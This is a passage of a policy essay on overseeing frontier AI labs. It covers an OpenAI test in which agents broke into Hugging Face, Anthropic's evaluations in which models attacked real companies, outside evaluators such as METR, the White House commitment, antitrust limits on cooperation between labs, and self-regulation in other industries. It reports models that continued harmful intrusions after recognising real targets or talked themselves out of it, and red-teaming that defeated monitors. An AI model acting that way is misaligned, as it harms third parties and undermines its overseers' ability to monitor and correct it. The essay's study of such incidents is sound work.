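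OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. It is moving risky work into better isolated environments and has clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The alarm on 27 June was genuine, so if OpenAI had had this rule then and had treated the alert as severe, it would have stopped the test two weeks before the break-in.

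In response, OpenAI locked away the research model and paused part of its training. On 26 August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, was still on hold "at significant cost". OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a detailed account of its errors, though Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had still not disclosed everything.

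### What Anthropic found in its own tests

Two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, Anthropic began to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. It saw signs of trouble on the first day and stopped all such tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, which it described a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The incidents involved six test runs, about one in every 23,500 it reviewed. In the worst case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three affected organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything.

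These cases were less serious than OpenAI's because no agents were working together and no model had to break out of anything. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The models had some excuse for treating real companies as part of the exercise, since Anthropic had called it a simulation.

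The three models responded differently to evidence suggesting that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 first suspected that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was not. An unreleased research model worked out that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic saw this as a possible sign of progress but warned against concluding much from three cases.

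In July Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. A month later it also named two alignment problems: the models had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. It admitted too that its big security effort in the spring had overlooked tests, especially those run by partners. In its training work, staff had sometimes dismissed genuine warnings from automated monitors as false alarms. OpenAI's on-call staff had similarly played down an automated warning in June.

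### Failure or fast repair

People who trust labs to handle safety themselves can point to how fast both companies moved. OpenAI disclosed its role two days after the decisive alert and published a full technical report five weeks after that. Anthropic published its results seven days after opening its search. The federal government was much slower. In mid-October, 12 weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, a White House task force held its first meeting and assigned an official to set up a way to report incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). In early December, the three serious federal bills on frontier AI were still proposals (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

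This comparison counts from when OpenAI recognised the problem. A team there had seen the first signs in late May, about eight weeks before the company stopped the tests, and the June alert came 22 days before the tests stopped. Hugging Face had also made the break-in public before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Nobody can tell whether OpenAI would have been as open if the victim had not noticed the break-in.

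It is also a little unfair to compare how quickly engineers and legislators respond. A law would not have repaired OpenAI's systems, but it could have required the company to monitor dangerous tests and decide in advance who must stop them. OpenAI adopted both measures within weeks of the incident, and neither needed a scientific breakthrough. It is unclear whether legislators would have thought of them. Using evidence gathered before the break-in, the Future of Life Institute had advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using models internally before widespread use rather than afterwards. That advice would not have covered this test exactly, but it addressed a closely related weakness.

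The failure seems to matter more than the repair in deciding who should be responsible for safety. OpenAI had money, skilled staff, working monitors and several warnings, and its routine practice still did not protect an outside company. The repair shows that a lab can correct itself quickly once a fault is public and embarrassing. OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to search its own records without a law requiring it, and Anthropic then urged other labs to do the same. But the earliest of the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July dated from April, and all three might have stayed in its files for much longer if OpenAI had not published.

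In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one. METR has documented dozens more incidents, involving all the major AI companies, in which agents clearly acted against their developers' or users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth. Without common logs, a lab that searches its records and publishes what it finds will look worse than a lab that never searches.

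## Whether outsiders can check a lab's safety work

A lab that searches its own records would not look worse than its rivals if outsiders searched every lab's records the same way. By the autumn of 2026 nearly all the leading labs had endorsed outside checks of some kind, but they had very different arrangements in mind. A consultant who tests a finished chatbot for a week is an independent evaluator, and so is an inspector who reads a company's internal messages for a year. The value of a check depends on several things:

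- Access. Evaluators need to see unreleased models, training records and internal incidents, because several of the worst dangers arise before release.
- Expertise. They have to know how a test can mislead, for example when a model behaves well because it recognises the test. There also have to be enough of them.
- Independence. If the lab chooses and pays the evaluators, it can replace them with friendlier ones.
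- Freedom to publish. Otherwise the public hears only the good news.
- A consequence. Somebody has to be able to make the lab fix a fault or delay a model when the finding is bad.

Strength on one point doesn't make up for weakness on another. For example, even highly skilled evaluators with complete access achieve little if the lab can withhold their report.

### What Anthropic granted

On 15 October Anthropic began to carry out Amodei's September promise of embedded evaluators. It announced that six people from the non-profit METR had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Their access was roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

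Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. It withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when an assessment really needs it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports both points and adds that the team works apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

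The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models earlier in the year and had later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove material in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can object publicly to a removal without revealing what was removed. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open.

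The day before the announcement, METR proposed that all developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. An evaluator who had interviewed those employees privately might have heard about the problem in time.

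Most evaluators will get less than METR. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access:

| Level | What evaluators see | Can they publish? | Who is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | Yes, subject to redactions they can dispute publicly | Nobody named so far |
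| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as the second level | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could in principle withhold an unfavourable review, so its outside check on biological weapons is weaker than its check on loss of control. Some control over publication is sensible, since a careless review might help someone make a weapon, but Anthropic could protect those details with redactions alone. The company says it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after the review.

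### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic requires its embedded evaluators to hold no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially. METR meets the condition on financial dependence. Donors fund it, and it takes no payment from labs for its assessments, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR does accept access and tokens (free use of the companies' models) from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

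The weaker point is how METR was appointed, since Anthropic selected it and can decline to renew the arrangement. METR also needs access to labs for much of its work. An organisation in that position might soften its findings without anyone asking it to.

METR's record gives some reassurance. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of people who used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because the sample and framing were poor, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could do all the research itself. To its credit, Anthropic still invited METR back, but a less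 confident company might have looked for another reviewer.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand an outside review. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the Trust had not done so for the August report and advises it to do so next time. METR reviewed two sections of the August report, but Anthropic can more easily drop a review it arranges itself than one the Trust demands.

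### Whether the access is really an employee's

OpenAI made the same promise in September and signed up its four outside assessors in November. thezvi calls both companies' promises excellent but thinks neither has entirely survived "contact with reality". In thezvi's view, both labs are doing useful things but are not giving evaluators the full access an employee has. Even a lab with no misconduct to hide has intellectual property to protect, which makes openness expensive and annoying.

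How much this matters depends on what the lab withholds. An evaluator rarely needs customer records or lawyers' letters to judge whether a model is dangerous. Withholding the model's architecture is more serious, because monitors often rely on reading a model's written reasoning, and a new architecture could let a model do more of its reasoning in a form nobody can read.

Outsiders have done well with narrower jobs. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents for misbehaviour. They found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in the spring, with a similar result. A lab has good reason to welcome such work because it identifies weaknesses to fix, but less reason to welcome a finding that it has misjudged its risks or is moving too fast.

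### The comparison with bank supervisors

In October Anthropic repeated Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors and explained it. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does, so examiners work inside the bank, where they can spot a dangerous bet before the public has to pay for it. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect, and Karpf had already objected that banks, unlike labs, must let their supervisors in.

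Security specialists have also questioned the size of the team. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate and draw on decades of practice. Krell expects METR's six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, because they will have as much to read as employees do. He still prefers the arrangement to nothing and would treat it as a pilot.

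Suppose a lab produces 1,000 internal records in a month and five of them reveal a serious problem. Evaluators who read 100 records chosen at random have about a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five. If they read 400, the chance rises to about 92%. Tips from employees would improve the odds, which is another argument for private interviews.

AI tools also make a small team less of a handicap than Krell suggests. They helped three people investigate the Hugging Face attack in six days. But a model can miss things when it screens records, and evaluators who use a lab's own models to screen records rely partly on the systems they are checking.

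METR agrees that it is short of people. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement describing METR and similar organisations as "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development. They struggle to build tests fast enough, and even to read and answer all the safety claims developers publish. The $71 million METR raised is about 0.05% of the money Anthropic had on hand in the autumn.

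### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

METR's most important work at Anthropic so far is a study of how much AI is accelerating the company's research. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published the results on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

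Access to internal models changed an outside assessment of the pace of AI progress. thezvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise kept its old pace. METR also had scores for three internal models. Their training had ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. With newer models included, the estimated speedup rose from 1.7 times, the figure Anthropic had given in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9 times.

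The study also shows why expertise matters. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and faster individuals do not speed up a whole company by the same factor. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in computing power, and attributed roughly 80% of it to the use of AI. It also gave two reasons to doubt its headline figure: the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

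Readers can check little of METR's evidence for themselves. For this study, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence for them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing a secret. These terms appear in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, in which METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

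One missing part is the analysis of bottlenecks that might soon slow progress. METR saw no evidence of a major one in the next 12 months, but said it had changed its mind several times during the study and was not confident. Outsiders have to take this finding on trust, though it may be the most consequential in the report because it bears on how much time everyone has to prepare.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a good argument, because rivals who copied Anthropic's methods would increase the danger that METR was measuring.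 But it applies to almost any evidence on this subject, since whatever explains the acceleration is useful to a competitor. A second evaluator or a government agency could read the same evidence in confidence, which would be worth doing here because researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it.

Redactions were much less of a problem earlier in the year. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might start to operate outside their control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Publication seems difficult mainly when the evidence of danger is also a trade secret, as it nearly always is for automated research.

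### A corrected risk report

METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with a confidential version and other internal data. According to KSL, it found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic had said in August that it did not believe its models had reached the point of making two years' progress in one. This could have been an honest mistake, since some of the strongest evidence came from models that finished training in August or later. Still, legislators and customers who relied on the public report would have thought they had more time than they did, and only someone with access to internal data could have corrected them.

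The correction arrived more than two months after the report. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in that time, and if it was improving its models at twice the old pace, it made as much progress as it previously would have in over four months. McCandlish said that METR's study was separate from the embedded evaluators' work, and that those evaluators should be able to raise such a problem sooner because they are always in the building.

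METR could not make Anthropic act on its findings. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, by her reading, Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic still released its next models four days after METR's report. The report was public and embarrassing, so it may well have influenced Anthropic's later admission that it had met the threshold and its delay of the next big training run, but both decisions were Anthropic's to make.

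### The White House commitment

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI met President Trump and signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The consultants Smith, Link and colleagues (2026), in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks each company for four layers of oversight, which the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sets out:

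1. The company adopts "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and how they behave.
2. It gives an internal team the authority to make sure that the controls work.
3. It hires an external auditor to evaluate how well it has carried out the first two steps.
4. An independent committee of its board oversees the internal team and reads the auditor's reports.

Duball adds that the controls are supposed to stop models from hacking into other systems, so the summer's incidents clearly shaped the text.

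The commitment could improve practice at some signatories, since internal auditors have no role in many safety frameworks. Zuckerberg and Huang, who had dismissed calls for common rules two weeks earlier, agreed to the same outside audit as their rivals. Zuckerberg told reporters after the meeting that the agreement was "a start".

The audit is a weak check on safety, though, because it examines whether a company has the controls and team it promised rather than whether its newest model is dangerous. A company with undemanding controls could pass by following them carefully, unless the auditor also judges whether they are "robust", and Cato notes that nobody has settled who defines that word.

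Under the agreement, each company picks its own auditor, who needs no government licence. Cato counts this as an advantage because it avoids the usual problems of state licensing. Michael Adjei of the security company Illumio objects in *Trump is trusting Big Tech to protect us from AI disasters* that companies will appoint the auditors, their own boards will review the findings, and the agreement doesn't specify what happens if a company falls short. Neither Duball nor Cato mentions a deadline for the first audit or a duty to publish the results. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

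The embedded evaluators at Anthropic are a stronger check than the commitment on nearly every point, even though a single company devised their arrangement and a president endorsed the commitment. METR can see unreleased models and publish without permission. The commitment covers more labs, but it promises the public neither of these things.

### Can a regulator enforce a public promise?

Cato suggests that the commitment, though voluntary, could work somewhat like a law for everyone who signs it, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. If a lab publicly promises an independent audit and then doesn't arrange one, the commission could argue that the promise was deceptive.

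This kind of enforcement would probably work best against a lab that skipped a step, such as hiring an auditor. Proving that a lab's existing controls were not robust would be much harder. Such enforcement also encourages vague promises, because a specific promise gives the commission more to use against a company than a promise to take safety seriously.

Cato points out that the text does not explain whether a good audit protects a company from legal action, or whether the penalty for a bad one would be a fine or something closer to a ban. That vagueness could let officials punish a lab they dislike, and Cato cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a sign that this could happen. If courts came to treat the commitment as what any careful company should do, they might apply the same standard to labs that never signed it, but Cato expects that to take time.

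The government has also shown little sign of wanting to use the commission this way. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with people who misuse AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, but not the commission.

Private lawsuits are another possible consequence. Cato argues that an audit trail would help courts distinguish recklessness from a genuine accident. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, in which the claimants argue that its agents' autonomy does not excuse the company. Audits could therefore make labs more careful, but also more reluctant to let evaluators write down what went wrong, since claimants' lawyers will read those records.

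### Government testers who need an invitation

Britain's AI Security Institute avoids the problem of pay because the government funds it. It also has a good reputation, and OpenAI has suggested giving it a central part in any new British system of AI rules. But as Adjei points out, it tests new models largely by invitation. American testing of frontier models before release is also voluntary, under an executive order that Trump signed in June.

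Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the institute. Mondaq treats the decision as evidence that Britain's voluntary approach has limits. A second opinion on the model would have been useful, because Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misbehaviour and thought the model might be harder to monitor.

The institute did test the next version, Mythos 5.2, before its release, so the lab and the institute were still working together. But if a lab can skip a test whenever it likes, the public cannot assume that the models that most need testing will be tested. The parliamentary committee that called British AI law patchy in September wants to establish the institute in law and create an independent oversight body beside it. That would make the institute more secure, but a lab could still refuse to hand over a model unless Parliament also made testing compulsory.

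## Whether rival labs can set common standards themselves

A legislature can require testing, but labs could also agree among themselves on common tests, or even agree to slow down together. Some of these agreements are risky under American antitrust law, which protects competition.

### What competitors may agree on

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains why courts could automatically condemn a joint slowdown. Labs that agreed to improve their models more slowly would be limiting what they sell, much as oil companies would if they agreed to pump less. If a court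 saw the deal as simply a limit on output, a good safety reason would probably not make it legal.

A safety argument may not help much under the rule of reason either. An American engineers' society barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, because companies cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself harms the public. Amodei's case for pacing resembles that defence, since he thinks competition makes labs hurry.

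Sharing test methods is safer. Two labs that use the same test for dangerous biological knowledge still decide separately what to build and when to sell it. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests this policy as a model for AI, but warns that it may not cover agreements about the pace of development. The two briefings imply roughly this order of risk:

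| What labs might do together | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Share software flaws, attack methods and incident reports | Low, if they leave out business plans |
| Develop common safety tests | Fairly low, if each lab decides how to use the results |
| Agree on conditions that every model must meet before release | Uncertain, since the conditions could limit output or shut out rivals |
| Exchange release dates or training budgets | High |
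| Agree to delay models or limit computing power | Highest |

### The waiver Amodei asked for

Amodei wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. A footnote to his essay mentions government mediation as another possibility. A waiver for conversations would let labs discuss their plans more freely, but it might not protect a later agreement to slow down. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

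Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". New rules could keep small competitors out, and the exemption could let the established labs stop competing with one another. Ferguson said this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian lab Cohere, made much the same complaint.

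Jensen Huang, who wants each lab to answer for its own products, also rejected the request. "When you're asking for regulation, don't ask for relief of the current ones," he said in an interview quoted in CNA's *AI firms should not get regulatory waivers, Nvidia CEO says on podcast*. He also objected to relief from product liability, which Amodei's November outline does not seek. Huang's company, Nvidia, had just bought Hugging Face, the victim of OpenAI's agents, for $13 billion.

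Many antitrust specialists agree that labs need no exemption, but their reason is that the law already allows a good deal of cooperation. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern. Miller also argues, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that labs have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

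The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about this. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The Justice Department can already give guidance through a business review letter, in which it tells a company whether it expects to challenge a proposed arrangement. One expert thought that a standard-setting organisation could work under present law. Another warned that industries have a long history of using safety as a pretext for standards that harm competition. The agencies are also revising their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026).

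Guidance would help because uncertainty can prevent even lawful cooperation. Just Security, a publication on law and national security, reports that employees of leading developers often blame their lawyers' antitrust worries for the lack of joint security work. The lawyers will not let researchers simply contact their counterparts at another lab. A start-up with few lawyers may find it even harder to get permission.

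But guidance binds only the agency that issues it, and private citizens can also sue. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers filed a class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages, meaning three times what the alleged slowdown cost customers.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and they cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. The case looks weak on these facts, because the executives endorsed different plans and none announced a shared schedule. A signed agreement to delay models would give future plaintiffs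 much better evidence.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a limited exemption. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) describes it as protection for companies that share threat information and coordinate their defences in good faith. PRIA, a website that summarises bills, reports that the exemption would also cover agreements to delay or limit AI releases. Companies would first have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the specific risk. If sued, they would have to prove they had acted only for security. These conditions are stricter than those of a general waiver. The exemption could cover a short joint delay after a dangerous discovery, but it seems less suited to slowing all frontier AI development for a year or two.

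Google and several AI safety groups support the bill, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. But on 1 December lawmakers were still discussing what to add to that bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so labs did not yet have the exemption.

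### What the labs already do together

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its staff work with the members on common methods for testing models and managing risks, and publish some of the results. The founders helped set up a fund of about $10 million for safety research. In 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Most of this work falls in the safer half of the legal table.

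The Frontier Model Forum cannot force a lab to do anything. Mark Thomas, who proposed an industry regulator in Lawfare in April 2026, points out that the Forum has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. Every major frontier lab except xAI belonged to it at that time. The Forum's six members kept more of their White House commitments than other signatories, but they were also large companies with more staff to do the work, so membership may not be the reason.

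The private talks among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI concerned a new body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that the talks began before Amodei's essay and grew out of a July proposal by Demis Hassabis. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver. *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* (Asianet Newsable) reports that the talks appeared to concern safety cooperation, not a slowdown. Lehane and Amodei can therefore both be right about the law, because Amodei wanted the option to coordinate the pace of development.

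Musk suggested that rival labs, including three or four leading Chinese companies, test one another's models before release. Competitors have the skill to find faults and good reason to look for them, but they also have a reason to exaggerate what they find. Each lab would also have to show its unreleased model to the companies most likely to copy it.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told Rubio-Licht that testers alone cannot change a company's conduct. Somebody also has to set measurement standards, report failed tests and require repairs.

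### Two plans for an industry regulator

Hassabis modelled his industry-funded, federally supervised body on the stockbrokers' regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). He wanted testing that was "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous", which is easier for a specialist body than for Congress. According to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), his plan, Altman's and Amodei's all include a single American-led body that sets standards, certifies compliance and restricts access to models it considers too dangerous. But Amodei wants a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, that can block a release itself.

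In July, the Trump administration was reportedly also considering a FINRA-style watchdog (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The voluntary commitment that six companies signed at the White House in September did not create one.

Thomas gives a more detailed plan for an industry regulator. Congress would create a new supervising agency, which would recognise the Frontier Model Forum as the regulator and give it powers it now lacks.

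| | Frontier Model Forum in 2026 | Under Thomas's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Nobody | Every company above limits for computing power, revenue and research spending |
| Who writes the rules | Members develop voluntary good practice | The Forum, with lab staff on its technical committees; the agency has the final say |
| Who sits on the board | Member companies' representatives | One director per member, plus independent directors whom the agency approves |
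| Who can punish | Nobody | The Forum can fine a lab, suspend a model or, in extreme cases, shut a lab down; the agency can overrule it |
| Who pays | Members | Members, through compulsory fees |

If a new model scored above a set level on the Forum's test for biological danger, the lab would have to run further tests before release and strengthen its safeguards if the results were poor. If the lab released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the lab. The agency might also be able to go to court if the Forum did nothing.

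Small changes, such as replacing an outdated test, could take effect immediately, and the agency could still suspend them later. FINRA has a similar arrangement, in which the SEC has 60 days to reverse a minor change. Larger changes would need public comment and the agency's approval, which Thomas expects to take months. This would reduce much of the worry about writing tests into law, because Congress would decide who makes the rules and leave the tests to people who can update them.

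Thomas's plan would also deal with the antitrust problem. FINRA can set common standards for more than 3,000 competing firms because Congress authorised the system. If a law made every lab test its models for two months before release, rival labs would not need to agree on the delay.

The main danger is that labs would write rules to suit themselves. Thomas wants a board that balances industry and independent directors, while the SEC requires a majority of independents at FINRA. An AI regulator might have a dozen member labs. If each had a seat, the regulator would need at least 13 qualified independent directors to outvote them, which is a lot in a field where most experts work for the labs.

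Money is less of an obstacle. FINRA's budget is $1.3 billion a year. A body with a tenth of that budget would cost a dozen labs about $11 million each per year and would have nearly twice what METR raised in six months. It could also pay evaluators market wages, which government agencies struggle to do.

Thomas acknowledges that financial self-regulation has had scandals. In 1994 a dispute over stock dealers' pricing led the SEC to demand more public representation on boards. The fraudster Bernie Madoff escaped notice for years among thousands of brokers. A dozen labs would be easier to watch, but each would have far more political influence than an ordinary broker.

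### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In December 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's main association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a programme that Canadian companies had begun three years earlier. Every member had to adopt codes on matters such as pollution, accident prevention and communication with neighbours. But for the first decade, members reported their own progress, no outside auditor had to check it, and the association did not expel companies for failing to comply.

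In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong. Members improved more slowly than non-members, and King and Lenox found no sign that the programme sped up their progress. They suspected that some companies joined to benefit from the group's good reputation without doing what the programme required.

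Poor performers may find it harder to improve, so this comparison alone does not prove that the programme failed. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, 2013) adjusts for such differences between companies that joined and companies that did not, using data from 1988 to 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

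In a companion study, the same two economists found a better result for industrial accidents. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a drop of more than two-thirds. The difference makes sense if companies mainly act on problems that hurt them. An explosion damages a company's own plant and makes the news, while the victims of slow pollution often cannot tell where it came from. By the same reasoning, a voluntary code for AI labs might improve the reliability of agents more than it reduces the chance of misuse by strangers.

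### Nuclear power: inspection with a regulator behind it

American nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after Three Mile Island to inspect their plants. Every company with a nuclear plant joined. About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies spends a week or two at each plant. The institute then grades the plant from 1 to 5, and its president presents the grades to all the chief executives at a private meeting. The industry's own insurer also uses the grades when it sets premiums.

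*Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) describes how the institute used these powers at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. The institute's inspectors had complained about the plant for years, but the owner's managers did little. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had slept in the control room. The institute then took its criticisms to the owner's board, and the company's top two executives soon left. Pressure from other companies therefore worked best once the government had shut the plant.

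The industry's record improved greatly. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 88% in 2000. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from around seven per reactor per year of operation in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. Some of this improvement must be due to stricter federal rules, better equipment and, later, competition in electricity markets. The institute missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, damage that neither the institute nor the federal regulator had noticed.

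Utilities could also cooperate more easily than labs can. In the 1980s most of them were regional monopolies, so an engineer from Illinois who inspected a plant in Georgia was not visiting a competitor, and a company lost no customers by sharing a better way to run a reactor. The institute kept its grades confidential to encourage frankness, and the public could rely on the federal regulator for published information.

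### DNA synthesis: careful companies ask for a law

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is trying to buy part of a dangerous virus by comparing the order with a database of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they look into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Many belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has a common screening procedure based on government guidance.

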